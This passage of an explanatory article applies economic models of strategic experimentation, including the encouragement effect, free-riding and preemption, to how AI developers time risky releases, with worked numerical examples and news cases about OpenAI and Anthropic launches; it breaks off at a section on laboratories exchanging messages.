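# Encouragement effects in research races: do rivals' expected disclosures speed up risky releases?

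## What a release reveals, wins and risks

A research race is a contest in which several organisations pursue similar results at the same time and each sees at least part of what the others achieve. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known contestants are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build large models and then decide when to *release* them, or let people outside the company use them. A *disclosure* is any act that lets rivals learn of an actor's results, whether a paper, an announcement, a demonstration or a release. If a developer expects a rival to disclose something soon, does it release its own system sooner, and with more danger left in it, than it otherwise would?

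Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or withhold a model, but do not model the timing of release. Timing still matters to the company, because delaying the release of a finished model has an opportunity cost in lost customers and revenue.

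### Disclosure, reward and harm

A release shows rivals, and the developer itself, something about whether the technology works. It also gives the developer a claim to the rewards for being first, such as customers, investment or scientific credit, and exposes people outside the developer to the faults that remain. A system's *residual harm* is the expected harm from the faults it still has on the day of its release. The *first-mover premium* is what a developer loses by releasing second instead of first.

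The economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) combine all of this in one model in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two firms each choose whether to deploy an AI system in the first of two periods or to hold it back and test it. Deployment reveals for certain whether the system is safe. A firm that enters alone with a safe system keeps more than half the market when its rival follows in the second period. An unsafe system causes harm worth D, but the firm pays only its liability, L, and everyone else bears the rest.

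Since a firm in this model can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, a release is also an *experiment*, a costly, risky action whose result gives information about whether a technology is good. This changes how much risk a firm will accept, even without a rival. Suppose a lone firm earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 5 if the system turns out to be unsafe. With only one period, it would release if the chance of an unsafe system were below 1/6, or about 17%. With a second period that counts as much as the first, it will release at up to 2/7, or about 29%, provided that its private tests catch fewer than half of unsafe systems. Above 1/6, the firm expects a loss in the first period but accepts it because a system that proves safe will also earn money in the second.

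Disclosure, reward and harm can come at different times. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not released. By 4 September the company had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra and said that it had overtaken Anthropic in software engineering, science and cybersecurity, according to Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*. Rivals therefore learned roughly how far OpenAI had got four weeks before the public could use the model or be harmed by it.

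What rivals learn also varies. They may learn that something is possible or how to do it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs, a shortcut that saves much of the time and cost of independent work. *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Beijing calls such accusations groundless. The theory introduced below deals with learning whether a technology is good. Copying is a separate channel that makes following cheaper, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

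### Two laboratories, one idea

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, each have an AI agent that can pay a small firm's invoices without supervision. Nobody yet knows whether such agents work well enough to trust. Alder could release its agent today or test it for another month.

Alder has a reason to wait for information, because Birch may release first and Alder could then learn from Birch's customers without having released its own agent. It also has a reason to hurry, because an early release might persuade Birch to run trials whose results Alder could use. The reward is another reason to hurry, since firms that have installed one agent seldom switch. The risk of harm is a reason to take the extra month, but how strong a reason depends on who bears the harm.

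To illustrate the conflict, suppose the month of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%, and a failure would cost Alder $20 million and other people $180 million. Testing therefore saves Alder $1 million in expectation and saves everyone else $9 million. Let the first-mover premium be $4 million, and ignore the month's sales. If Alder is sure that Birch will not release this month, it tests. If Alder puts the chance of a Birch release at 25%, the expected loss of the premium is $1 million and Alder is indifferent. At 50%, the expected loss is $2 million and Alder releases today, even though its own system is unchanged and Birch has not yet acted.

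That calculation leaves out the value of watching Birch. Suppose seeing Birch's results first would be worth $3 million to Alder. With a 50% chance of seeing them, waiting brings $1.5 million in expected information plus the $1 million from testing. The total of $2.5 million exceeds the $2 million at risk, so Alder waits after all. The same expectation about a rival can therefore speed up a release or delay it.

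Economists have names for these motives. The *encouragement effect*, which Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed in *Strategic Experimentation*, is experimenting more or sooner because one's own experiment will lead others to run useful experiments later. *Free-riding* is experimenting less or later because others' results will arrive without one's own experiment. *Preemption* is acting early so that a rival does not take the reward of being first. The encouragement effect and preemption are easy to confuse because both bring action forward, but Alder wants Birch to act afterwards under the first and would prefer that Birch never acted under the second. In the case where Alder released today at a 50% chance, it was preempting.

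### The two-armed bandit

Economists study these motives formally with the *two-armed bandit*, a model named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player chooses repeatedly between a safe option, or arm, of known value and a risky one of unknown value. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), the safe arm pays a steady income. The risky arm is either good, in which case it pays lump sums at random times and beats the safe arm on average, or bad, in which case it never pays. Several players face copies of the same machine and see everything the others do and receive, so the first lump sum any player receives proves to all of them that the risky arm is good. The paper's examples are health authorities trying a new drug beside an established one and oil companies exploring a new site. For an AI developer, the safe arm might be continuing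 to sell a proven product, and the risky arm releasing a new kind of system.

A player's *belief*, written p, is the probability it gives to the risky arm being good. Bayes' rule fixes how p moves with the evidence. The arithmetic is simplest in Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, where players act in separate turns. Each experiment costs c, and a good arm pays m with probability λ. A success lifts the belief to 1. After a failure it falls from p to

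p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p].

If p starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.4, a good arm fails 60% of the time. A bad arm always fails, so one failure lowers p to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, and a second lowers it to about 0.26.

At some point a player should give up. The belief below which it stops experimenting is its *cut-off*, and the cut-off depends on *discounting*, the practice of giving later payoffs less weight than present ones. If δ is the weight of a payoff one period away, Renault and colleagues give the cut-off of a player acting alone as

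p* = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + (λm − c)(1 − δ(1 − λ))].

If an experiment costs 1 and the prize is 5, experimenting at any belief below 0.5 loses money on average in the current period. The player may still carry on, because a success would open up gains in every later period. A more patient player experiments for longer. With δ at 0.8, the cut-off belief is 0.28 and the player quits after two failures. With δ at 0.95, the cut-off is 0.10 and the player quits after five.

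A lack of news can encourage researchers as well as discourage them. In their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) allow for both breakthroughs, which a good arm produces at rate λG, and breakdowns, which a bad arm produces at rate λB. As long as neither occurs, the belief p that the arm is good changes at the rate −(λG − λB)p(1 − p), multiplied by the total amount of experimentation. The belief therefore falls if λG is larger, as for a laboratory seeking a discovery, and rises if λB is larger, as for a developer whose released agent has so far caused no accident.

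Keller and colleagues assume that all players' risky arms are of the same type. Competing AI systems are only partly alike, which Choi and colleagues model with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Suppose Alder gives its own system a 20% chance of being unsafe and ρ is 0.5. Leaving aside Alder's private tests, a Birch release that proves safe lowers that chance to 10%, and one that proves unsafe raises it to 60%. If ρ were 0, Alder would learn nothing about its own system from Birch's release and would have no reason to wait for it.

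### Hazard rate and equilibrium

Alder can express how soon it expects Birch to move as a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a rival discloses or releases, given that it has not yet done so. If the hazard is a constant h per month, the chance of a release within t months is 1 − e^(−ht) and the average wait is 1/h months. In the example without the value of watching, Alder was indifferent at a 25% chance over one month, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.29 and an average wait of three and a half months. Preemption can therefore outweigh a month of testing even when a rival's release is not imminent.

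Outsiders can only estimate this hazard, and announcements change their estimates. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that any release could be delayed. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic were now on different release timelines. OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September. A competitor that took the pause to mean a long delay would have underestimated the hazard.

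Birch is making the same calculation about Alder, so each laboratory's hazard depends on the other's plan. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own plan. Suppose that Birch is in exactly Alder's position, that watching has no value, and that laboratories which release together each lose half of the $4 million premium. If both test, each loses $2 million by sharing first place and gains $1 million from testing, a net loss of $1 million. Either could avoid that loss by releasing today, which would secure first place outright and give up only the $1 million gain from testing. If both release today, each loses $2 million, but a laboratory that switched to testing would lose the whole premium and gain $1 million from testing, a net loss of $3 million. Both releasing today is therefore the only equilibrium, although each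 laboratory would be $1 million better off if both tested.

Games that unfold over time need a further restriction. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001), each player's plan is the best reply at every point in the game and depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In the bandit model of Keller and colleagues, the shared belief summarises those events. The restriction keeps the mathematics manageable but excludes plans such as "I hold back for as long as you have held back", which depend on past conduct even when it no longer affects payoffs.

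### Expecting a disclosure and reacting to one

The discussion so far concerns disclosures that developers expect from rivals. Developers also respond to disclosures that have already happened, and press accounts of races often mix the two. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", and the company reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward from late December to as early as 9 December, according to The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model in 'code red' response*. OpenAI was reacting to results it could already see on public tests, so its response did not depend on a hazard rate. The earlier date also does not show that the model was less safe. At the launch, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told Fortune (2025) that the company was improving on nearly every dimension of safety.

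The distinction between reacting to a rival's release and anticipating one affects both the theory and the evidence. Once a rival has released, the developer can no longer be first. It updates its belief and works out how to catch up. A developer that expects a release acts on a probability, and may cut its testing short to beat a system that never appears. Reactions are also much easier to find in the record because they follow a rival's launch, whereas a release that a developer hurried out in anticipation may have no visible trigger.

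Company policies contain both kinds of reasoning. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", and promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This provision applies only after an actual release. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models that it could not control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, which Axios quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others "moved forward" without strong mitigations, the world could end up less safe. This argument depends on what rivals would do, not on a particular release. It weighs against pausing, as preemption does, but it is not strictly preemption because the loss it describes is one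 of safety, not of the reward for being first. It also differs from the encouragement effect, since Anthropic does not hope to learn from its rivals' systems.

Sometimes the order of releases cannot show why a company released when it did. On 22 September 2026, days after the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Building a model takes much longer than that, so OpenAI's models must have been close to ready. The short gap is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the date long before, having expected Anthropic's launch, or having reacted to it.

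## How others' future experiments bring one's own forward

Suppose Alder and Birch have both nearly lost faith in their invoice-paying agents. If Alder runs one more trial and it goes well, Birch will start running trials again, and Alder can learn from those as well as from its own. Alder therefore has a reason to run a trial it would have skipped if Birch did not exist.

Bolton and Harris argue that players who expect others to experiment later will experiment more now, because doing so brings forward the time at which the others' information arrives. The risky arm in their model yields a continuous but noisy income, so the players' common belief moves up and down in tiny steps. More experimentation now gives that belief more chances to rise to a level at which everyone experiments.

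In its strict sense, the encouragement effect means that others' future experiments bring one's own forward. In the models below, players gain nothing by being first and lose nothing when another player succeeds, so they have no reason to preempt each other. All players also see each other's results, and hiding them would change the incentives.

### Two conditions

In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) call a player a "pioneer" if they consider experimenting at a belief where a lone player would already have given up. They trace the encouragement effect to two conditions: the pioneer's experiment must make others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments must benefit the pioneer.

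Either condition can fail for Alder. If Birch is going to release its agent whatever happens, Alder's trial won't bring Birch's results forward, and Alder may as well free-ride by waiting for them. If Birch would respond to a successful trial only by selling a copy of Alder's agent to the same kind of customer, Alder might learn nothing from the response and so have no reason to want it.

Rivals' expected disclosures therefore encourage a developer in this sense only if it expects its own experiment to prompt them and needs the information they contain.

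### When one success settles the question

The simplest bandit model, the exponential model of Keller and colleagues, does not meet the requirement that others' experiments be useful. In this model, only a good arm ever produces a success, and Birch resumes experimenting only if Alder has one. By then Alder knows the arm is good, so Birch's experiments can't teach it anything more. A pioneer in this position therefore faces the same choice as a player with no rivals.

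The cut-offs show the result. Let λ be the rate at which a good arm pays, m the average prize, s the income from the safe arm and r the discount rate, so that a payoff t years away has the weight e^(−rt). A lone player stops at the belief

p* = μs / [(μ + 1)(λm − s) + μs], where μ = r/λ.

Suppose a good agent wins Alder one contract a year on average, each contract is worth 2, the safe product earns 1 a year and the discount rate is 1. Then μ is 1, and Alder alone would stop at a belief of 1/3. If Alder and Birch pooled their interests, r/2 would replace r and the cut-off would fall to 1/4. When they act separately and play the symmetric equilibrium, in which both follow the same plan, they stop at 1/3, as each would alone.

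At optimistic beliefs, both laboratories experiment, so evidence arrives twice as fast as it would with one. Keller and colleagues show that the total amount of evidence is the same in every equilibrium in which the players use one arm at a time and switch arms a limited number of times, and only the rate varies. Neither laboratory runs an experiment at a belief where it would have quit on its own, so the faster disclosures after Birch enters the field are not an encouragement effect, though they might look like one to an outsider.

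Players who swap roles infinitely often within a finite time are an exception. None of them is ever the last to experiment, so they can gather nearly the efficient amount of evidence, though still too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2022) treats these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no counterpart in a game where players move at set intervals.

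### When a success leaves some doubt

Keller and Rady use a Poisson model, named after the random process that governs when prizes arrive. They change one assumption by letting a bad arm also produce a prize occasionally, so a success is evidence that the arm is good but no longer proof.

Write λ1 for the success rate of a good arm and λ0 for the lower rate of a bad one. At belief p, the expected success rate is λ(p) = pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0, and a success lifts the belief to

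j(p) = λ1p / λ(p).

The cut-off for N players who maximise their joint payoff is

p*_N = μ_N(s − λ0m) / [(μ_N + 1)(λ1m − s) + μ_N(s − λ0m)],

where μ_N is the positive solution of r/N + λ0 − μ(λ1 − λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ. Setting N to 1 gives the cut-off of a player acting alone.

If a bad agent wins a contract by luck once every five years and the other numbers stay the same as before, λ1 is 1 and λ0 is 0.2. Solving for μ numerically gives 1.477 for one laboratory and 0.807 for two. A lone laboratory stops at a belief of about 0.263, while two that cooperate stop at about 0.211. A laboratory that cared only about current income would stop much earlier, at 0.375.

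Suppose the belief has fallen to 0.25 and Alder then wins a contract. The expected success rate at that belief is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the belief jumps to 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Even counting only current income, experimenting now pays better than the safe product, so Birch rejoins. Alder still sees a 37.5% chance that its agent is bad, so Birch's results are useful to it, and both conditions hold.

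Whether this is enough to make Alder experiment depends on the price. At a belief p, an experiment costs Alder s − λ(p)m a year in lost income. If Alder would otherwise stop for good, a brief further trial is worthwhile when

λ(p)[u(j(p)) − s] / r ≥ s − λ(p)m,

where u(j(p)) is the average yearly income, suitably discounted, that Alder can expect after a success. Take a belief of 0.262, just below the lone cut-off. The trial costs 0.181 a year and successes come at a rate of 0.41 a year, so a success has to raise Alder's later income by at least 0.441. On its own, Alder would gain 0.432 from a success and would stop. With Birch experimenting beside it after the success, Alder would gain about 0.447, so it carries on. The difference of 0.015 is what Birch's future experiments are worth to Alder.

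At 0.25, however, Alder gives up by the same calculation, although the two laboratories together would want it to continue. A success would need to add 0.5 to Alder's income, but it would add only 0.43 even if Birch cooperated fully.

Keller and Rady prove that some encouragement occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this model, whereas Bolton and Harris had shown it only for the symmetric equilibrium of theirs. The proof is by contradiction. If all players stopped at the lone cut-off, a success there could be worth no more to each of them than to a lone player, since otherwise somebody would want to continue. In the example, however, a success at the lone cut-off raises the belief to 0.64, where every player wants to experiment and each also receives the others' results without having to produce them. A success is therefore worth more to a player in a group than to a lone player,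 so at least one player will experiment below the lone cut-off.

### Why there is still too little experimentation

The same public results that encourage Alder to experiment also give it a reason to experiment less. Bolton and Harris observed that Birch's experiments today can substitute for Alder's, while Birch's later experiments make Alder's experiment today more valuable. The substitution leads to free-riding, and the added value produces the encouragement effect. Free-riding is the stronger effect in their model and in both of Keller and Rady's.

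The shortfall arises because a laboratory acting alone weighs its own benefit from an experiment against the full cost, while two cooperating laboratories weigh the benefit to each of them against half the cost. Near the cooperative cut-off, the benefit to each laboratory is only about half the cost, so Alder and Birch, each acting alone, both prefer the safe product.

In the example, experimentation still stops well short of the efficient point. Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which two players both experiment when their belief is high and then take turns, one experimenting while the other watches. With the numbers above, Alder and Birch would both experiment until their belief fell to about 0.34, take turns until it fell to about 0.261, and then stop. Encouragement lowers the stopping point from 0.263 to 0.261, which is about 4% of the way to the efficient point of 0.211.

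Encouragement can have a larger effect in larger groups. Hörner and colleagues work through a case with five players, similar success rates and a faint continuous signal. A lone player stops experimenting at a belief of 0.45, five players in symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.40, and five cooperating players stop at 0.27. Encouragement therefore moves the stopping point more than a quarter of the way from the lone player's to the cooperative one. But the equilibrium players cut back well before they stop, experimenting at full strength only above a belief of 0.53.

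Free-riding also slows research down. At intermediate beliefs in the symmetric equilibrium, each player divides its effort between the two arms, and the share that goes to the risky arm shrinks as the belief falls. Keller and Rady show that this share shrinks so fast that the belief does not reach the stopping point in finite time, so research never ends but produces less and less.

There is no equilibrium in which each laboratory sticks to its own cut-off and the more determined one carries on after the other quits. Keller and colleagues explain why with the two-player case of their exponential model. The player who will have to finish the work alone is in no hurry to reach that stage, so it holds back while the other is still willing to experiment. The other player, who will free-ride at the end, is willing to do some of the work first to get there sooner. The two must therefore swap roles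 at least once.

When players take turns experimenting, evidence arrives at a steady rate. Without the encouragement effect, the last player to experiment must carry out the final stage alone and ends up worse off than under the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and Rady find that with encouragement, sufficiently frequent turns can leave every player better off, including the last.

A sponsor might try to fix the shortfall by rewarding whoever persists longest. Keller and Rady examine an equilibrium in which the last experimenter receives a larger share of the gains after a success. The players then experiment over a wider range of beliefs and so persist longer, but they may experiment less early on, when beliefs are more optimistic, because the player with the smaller share joins in later.

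### Technologies that build on each other

Players can discover a slot machine's quality but not change it, whereas researchers can also improve a technology, and a success may open up further ones. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, Li (2021) replaces the single risky arm with a line of possible technologies whose quality rises and falls at random along it. Players explore to push the frontier outwards, or earn income by using the best technology found so far. Every discovery is available to all players.

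A player in this model gives up when the latest prototypes have fallen too far behind the best existing technology. Encouragement again occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium, because a good discovery brings others back to exploring. No player free-rides all the time, because one that did would be better off restarting exploration at the point where everybody else had stopped.

In the symmetric equilibrium of Bolton and Harris's model, when players expect experimenting to reduce their current income, each player's effort shrinks towards zero as more players join. Li shows that encouragement can instead overcome free-riding in a large group if the players are patient enough and the technology has "increasing returns to cooperation". With such returns, each player gains so much from what the others may build later that it keeps exploring. Under decreasing returns, the payoff per player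 would level off however many players cooperated.

AI development resembles Li's model in that new systems build on old ones. The model fits less well where developers keep their methods secret, because its players can all use a discovery as soon as one of them makes it. Li's result gives a reason not to dismiss encouragement as small based on the two-laboratory example, but it depends on both the players' patience and the shape of returns, so it does not establish that encouragement is large among AI companies.

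### Patience and promises

Encouragement depends on how patient the players are. In the Poisson example, a completely impatient laboratory stops at 0.375 whatever Birch plans to do, because it gives no weight to anything Birch might reveal later.

The effect also disappears at the other extreme, when players do not discount the future at all. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, study such players and give them a little free background information, so that they would eventually learn the truth even if nobody experimented. Each player tries to minimise the total income it loses by not knowing the truth from the start. Its best action at any moment depends on the current belief and on how much the others are experimenting then. The others' future plans do not affect it, so free-riding remains but encouragement does not. The strict effect therefore needs players who care about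 the future but would still rather have its information sooner.

The shortage of experimentation also depends on the Markov restriction. Hörner and colleagues drop it, so Alder and Birch can follow a plan such as "experiment for as long as the other does, and stop if it stops". A laboratory that skips a day of experiments loses only its own evidence for that day under a Markov strategy, but under this plan it can lose the other laboratory's evidence too. It therefore weighs the benefit of all the experiments against the cost of its own, much as a cooperative would.

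Hörner and colleagues find that such plans can achieve the efficient amount of experimentation whenever part of the news arrives continuously, as in the Bolton–Harris model. Continuous news changes the belief only slightly at a time. If Birch shirks near the efficient cut-off, the belief will almost certainly still be too low a moment later for either laboratory to want to experiment alone, so Alder's threat to stop is believable.

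The threat of punishment is weaker when a single success raises the belief sharply. If all news comes as separate successes, players can experiment efficiently only if a success at the cooperative cut-off leaves the belief at or below the lone cut-off. In the example, a success at the cooperative cut-off of 0.211 raises the belief to 0.573, far above the lone cut-off of 0.263. Alder would want to experiment at that level even if Birch had shirked, so Birch would go unpunished after a success. Solving the equation that Hörner and colleagues give for this case puts the lowest stopping belief at about 0.2585, in the limit where players can change their actions very often. That is better than 0.261 but still far from 0.211. When one success is conclusive, threats cannot extend experimentation past the lone cut-off.

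These equilibria show that sharing information does not always lead to free-riding. They require each laboratory to see immediately whether the other has stopped, and to carry out its threat.

### When the news is an accident

A laboratory that releases an AI agent may learn more from whether anything goes wrong than from the agent's successes. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, adapt their model to learning from failures. The risky arm is now a new technology that sometimes fails, causing a loss to whoever is using it. A good technology fails rarely or never, and a bad one fails more often.

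Keller and Rady use aircraft batteries to illustrate the problem. Lithium-ion batteries are lighter than nickel–cadmium ones, but after investigators suspected them of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Each manufacturer could learn from the other's experience. Keller and Rady suggest that this learning alone would lead the manufacturers to try the new battery sooner, even if neither had a motive to preempt the other.

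Encouragement persists when a single accident proves that the technology is bad, although it vanished when a single success proved it good. Each month that Alder, the pioneer, uses the technology without an accident makes Birch slightly more confident that it is safe, until Birch is ready to use it too. These months do not prove the technology safe, so Alder can still learn from Birch. If Birch then has an accident, Alder can withdraw before suffering one itself.

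The effect can be much larger than in the example with successes. In Keller and Rady's illustration, a safe technology costs 2 a year, each accident costs 8 and the discount rate is 1. The new technology is either good, and never causes accidents, or bad, and causes one a year on average. By their formula, a lone user would adopt it only if the belief that it was good were at least 0.60, while two cooperating users would adopt it at 0.50. Solving for the symmetric equilibrium gives about 0.54, so encouragement closes more than half the gap between those two thresholds. Once the belief passes two-thirds, free-riding disappears and both users behave exactly as cooperating users would.

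Suppose that Alder's internal tests are slowly raising its belief that its agent is good. If Alder expects to experiment alone, it waits until that belief reaches 0.60. If it expects Birch to join after a quiet start, it can begin at 0.54. The release then comes sooner, with a 46% chance that the agent is bad instead of 40%. (The model doesn't include internal tests, which would themselves give Alder some reason to wait.) Alder accepts the extra risk because Birch will later share the work of finding out whether the agent is good, not because the two are competing for customers.

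A player can even do better by going first than by waiting. In the most unequal two-player equilibrium that Keller and Rady describe, one player volunteers when the belief is low, and the other takes over if nothing goes wrong. The player that waited gets no benefit from the volunteer's work, because it has to bear the next stretch of risk itself while the volunteer watches without taking any. This advantage comes from the order in which they take the risk, so it would exist even if there were no market to win.

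### When outsiders bear the harm

Economists who study these games usually welcome encouragement. Information is a public good, and each player ignores the benefit its experiments bring to the others, so players run too few. Anything that induces more experimentation, up to the cooperative level, makes the players better off.

That verdict depends on who is in the model. Keller and Rady note that one player's actions affect another's payoff only by changing beliefs. The player who runs an experiment bears its cost, and everyone else learns from it. The model has no customers or bystanders who could be hurt. An AI release with residual harm is different, particularly if the developer bears only part of the damage.

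Suppose, in the accident example, that the user still loses 8 in each accident but other people also lose an amount e. A lone user still starts when the belief that the technology is good reaches 0.60, and two users who encourage each other still start at 0.54. Counting everyone's losses, the two users should adopt the technology only if the belief is at least 1 − 6/(12 + e). With no outside harm, this threshold is 0.50, as before. If outsiders lose 1.15 in each accident, about a seventh of what the user loses, the threshold rises to 0.54, which is where the two users already start in equilibrium. If outsiders lose 3, it rises to 0.60, the same as a lone user's starting point, so all of the encouragement is harmful. If they lose as much as the user does, nobody should start below 0.70.

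Fairly small harms can also reverse the conclusion in the example where the news is a success. Suppose each year of using the risky arm harms outsiders by 0.11, about a ninth of what the safe product earns in a year, whether the arm is good or bad. The best stopping belief for two laboratories then rises from 0.211 to 0.263, which is where a lone laboratory stops. With a harm of 0.2, it rises to 0.309, so even a laboratory with no rivals experiments for too long.

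Once harm to outsiders is large enough, free-riding becomes useful, because a developer that waits for others' results exposes fewer people to its own system. Outsiders may also gain from an experiment, for instance if it leads to a technology worth more to them than its price. Those gains would offset e, and if they exceeded the harm, the case for more experimentation would be even stronger than the original models imply.

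## When rivals see the action but not the result

Until now, Alder and Birch have seen each other's trials and results. Suppose instead that Birch can see Alder start another trial of its invoice-paying agent but can't see how the last one went. If a laboratory would probably give up after a failure, Birch may take the new trial as a sign that the last one succeeded, and resume its own trials. Alder can exploit this by running another trial even after a failure, to keep Birch experimenting, and then learning from what Birch does next.

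Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, work out when this is worthwhile. As in the strict encouragement effect, Alder experiments more to get useful experiments from Birch, but here Birch responds to Alder's decision to continue rather than to Alder's results. Neither motive is preemption, because neither laboratory gains by being first.

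When one success settles the question, the encouragement effect occurs only if results are hidden. If Birch cannot see Alder's results, it may resume its research after Alder has failed, while Alder still needs the information.

### Success, failure and persistence

The game is the turn-based bandit introduced earlier, with cost c, prize m and success chance λ. Each laboratory moves once per period. Each sees which arm the other chooses, but only the laboratory that runs an experiment knows whether it succeeded.

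Once a laboratory has had a success, it knows that the risky arm is good and experiments at every turn. If Birch chooses the safe arm, Alder can therefore conclude that all of Birch's experiments so far have failed. If Birch keeps experimenting, it may have succeeded or may still be searching. Alder has to judge how likely Birch would be to continue without a success, which depends on what Birch has inferred from Alder's persistence.

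Renault and colleagues prove that the two laboratories could not mislead each other for ever, each putting its own failures down to bad luck and the other's persistence down to success. If Alder comes to expect Birch to continue whatever happens, Alder learns nothing more from Birch's persistence. Alder then grows more pessimistic as its own failures accumulate, until it quits.

### The encouragement cut-off

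With a success chance of 0.3, a prize of 10, a cost of 1, a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a prior belief of 0.5, laboratories that see each other's results stop after six failures, when their shared belief falls below the lone cut-off of 0.119. Renault and colleagues find the joint optimum by replacing δ with its square root in the formula for the lone cut-off, because a planner directing both laboratories can act twice per period. This gives a cut-off of 0.071, and the belief falls below it after eight failures.

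Now suppose that each laboratory sees the other's trials but not their results, and that both still plan to stop after six failures in total. Birch moves first, so Alder runs the sixth trial, which fails. Birch then stops, so Alder can infer that Birch's three trials failed too. Alder's belief is now 0.105, and the plan requires it to stop. But if Alder runs a seventh trial, Birch will conclude that the sixth succeeded and run another trial of its own.

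The seventh trial loses Alder 0.68 on average in the current period. It has a 3.2% chance of success, and a success would be worth 18 in later profits, so the expected future gain is 0.57, which is too little to justify the trial on its own. But the trial also prompts Birch to run one, and there is a 2.2% chance that Alder's fails and Birch's succeeds. Alder would learn of that success a period later, when it would be worth 16.2, which adds 0.36 to the expected gain. The total gain of 0.93 exceeds the loss, so Alder should bluff.

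When Alder stops at its next turn, Birch realises that Alder had been bluffing and continues only if its own trial succeeded. Alder therefore learns Birch's result by seeing whether Birch continues.

The *encouragement cut-off* is the belief at which a laboratory is indifferent about running one trial to get one more from the other. Writing g for λm − c, the average profit per use of a good arm, it is

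p̂ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

In the example, p̂ is 0.085, between the lone and joint cut-offs. Renault and colleagues prove that the gap between p̂ and the joint cut-off is always smaller than the effect of two failures. p̂ is close to the joint cut-off because a bluffing laboratory pays for one experiment and learns from two, while a planner pays for one experiment and counts its benefit to two laboratories.

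These results depend on what Renault and colleagues call "reasonable" beliefs. A laboratory that sees the other stop must infer that the other has failed, and must draw no inference from a single new trial immediately afterwards. In any equilibrium with such beliefs, a laboratory whose belief is below p̂ does not experiment.

### How many extra experiments

In every Nash equilibrium with private results, the laboratories run at least as many failed trials before stopping as they would if results were public.

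Renault and colleagues also find an upper limit on the number of failed trials, but only for equilibria with reasonable beliefs in which neither laboratory randomises. If the prior is above the lone cut-off and the optimal number of failed trials is N**, the equilibrium number lies between N** − 2 and 2N**. They describe this as between one and two times the optimum, treating a shortfall of two as negligible. With an optimum of eight, the range is 6 to 16. Their proof narrows this to between 7 and 14, because it takes seven failures to push the belief below p̂, and neither laboratory will run more than seven trials.

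However, the example has no equilibrium of this kind. If Birch treats an extra trial as proof of success, an unsuccessful Alder will always run one. But if Alder always runs one, Birch learns nothing from it, so Birch does not respond and Alder has no reason to bluff. The laboratories must therefore randomise, with Alder bluffing and Birch responding only some of the time. The results that still apply guarantee at least six failed trials and some chance of seven or more. Renault and colleagues describe a smaller case in which public results would lead to one trial and the optimum is two. Randomising in that case leads to one, two or three trials.

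An equilibrium without randomising exists if the success chance is 0.25, the discount factor 0.5 and the prior 0.45. With public results, the laboratories would stop after two failures, although the joint optimum is to stop after three. With private results, they stop after four. Alder and Birch each run a trial that fails, and each lowers its belief to 0.380, because neither knows about the other's failure. Both then run a second trial. They would have done the same after a success, so neither learns the other's first result from seeing it continue. When the second trials also fail, Alder's belief drops to 0.315, below the encouragement cut-off of 0.332, and Alder stops. Birch infers that both of Alder's trials failed and stops as well.

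In this case, the two laboratories run too many trials because each counts only its own failures, not because either is bluffing. When Birch begins the fourth trial, it gives the agent a 38% chance of being good, but someone who had seen the first three results would give it 26%.

Birch can still free-ride by skipping the fourth trial and waiting to see whether Alder continues, which would reveal Alder's results. It runs the trial only because its belief is above 0.369, the cut-off for a laboratory that is about to learn its rival's results. Very patient laboratories would prefer to wait, so this simple equilibrium exists for them only if a good arm succeeds almost every time.

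The limit of twice the optimum depends on restricting the laboratories to reasonable beliefs. In the earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues construct Nash equilibria with about 2.3 times the optimal number of trials. The laboratories agree to a long run of trials, after which each reveals its results by continuing or stopping. If one quits early, the other keeps experimenting forever, whatever its results, so the quitter can't learn anything by watching. A laboratory that kept failing would not want to carry out this threat.

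### When the laboratories can talk

Alder and Birch could also tell each other how their trials went. *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) studies a similar game in which the players move at the same time and can exchange free messages that nobody can verify.

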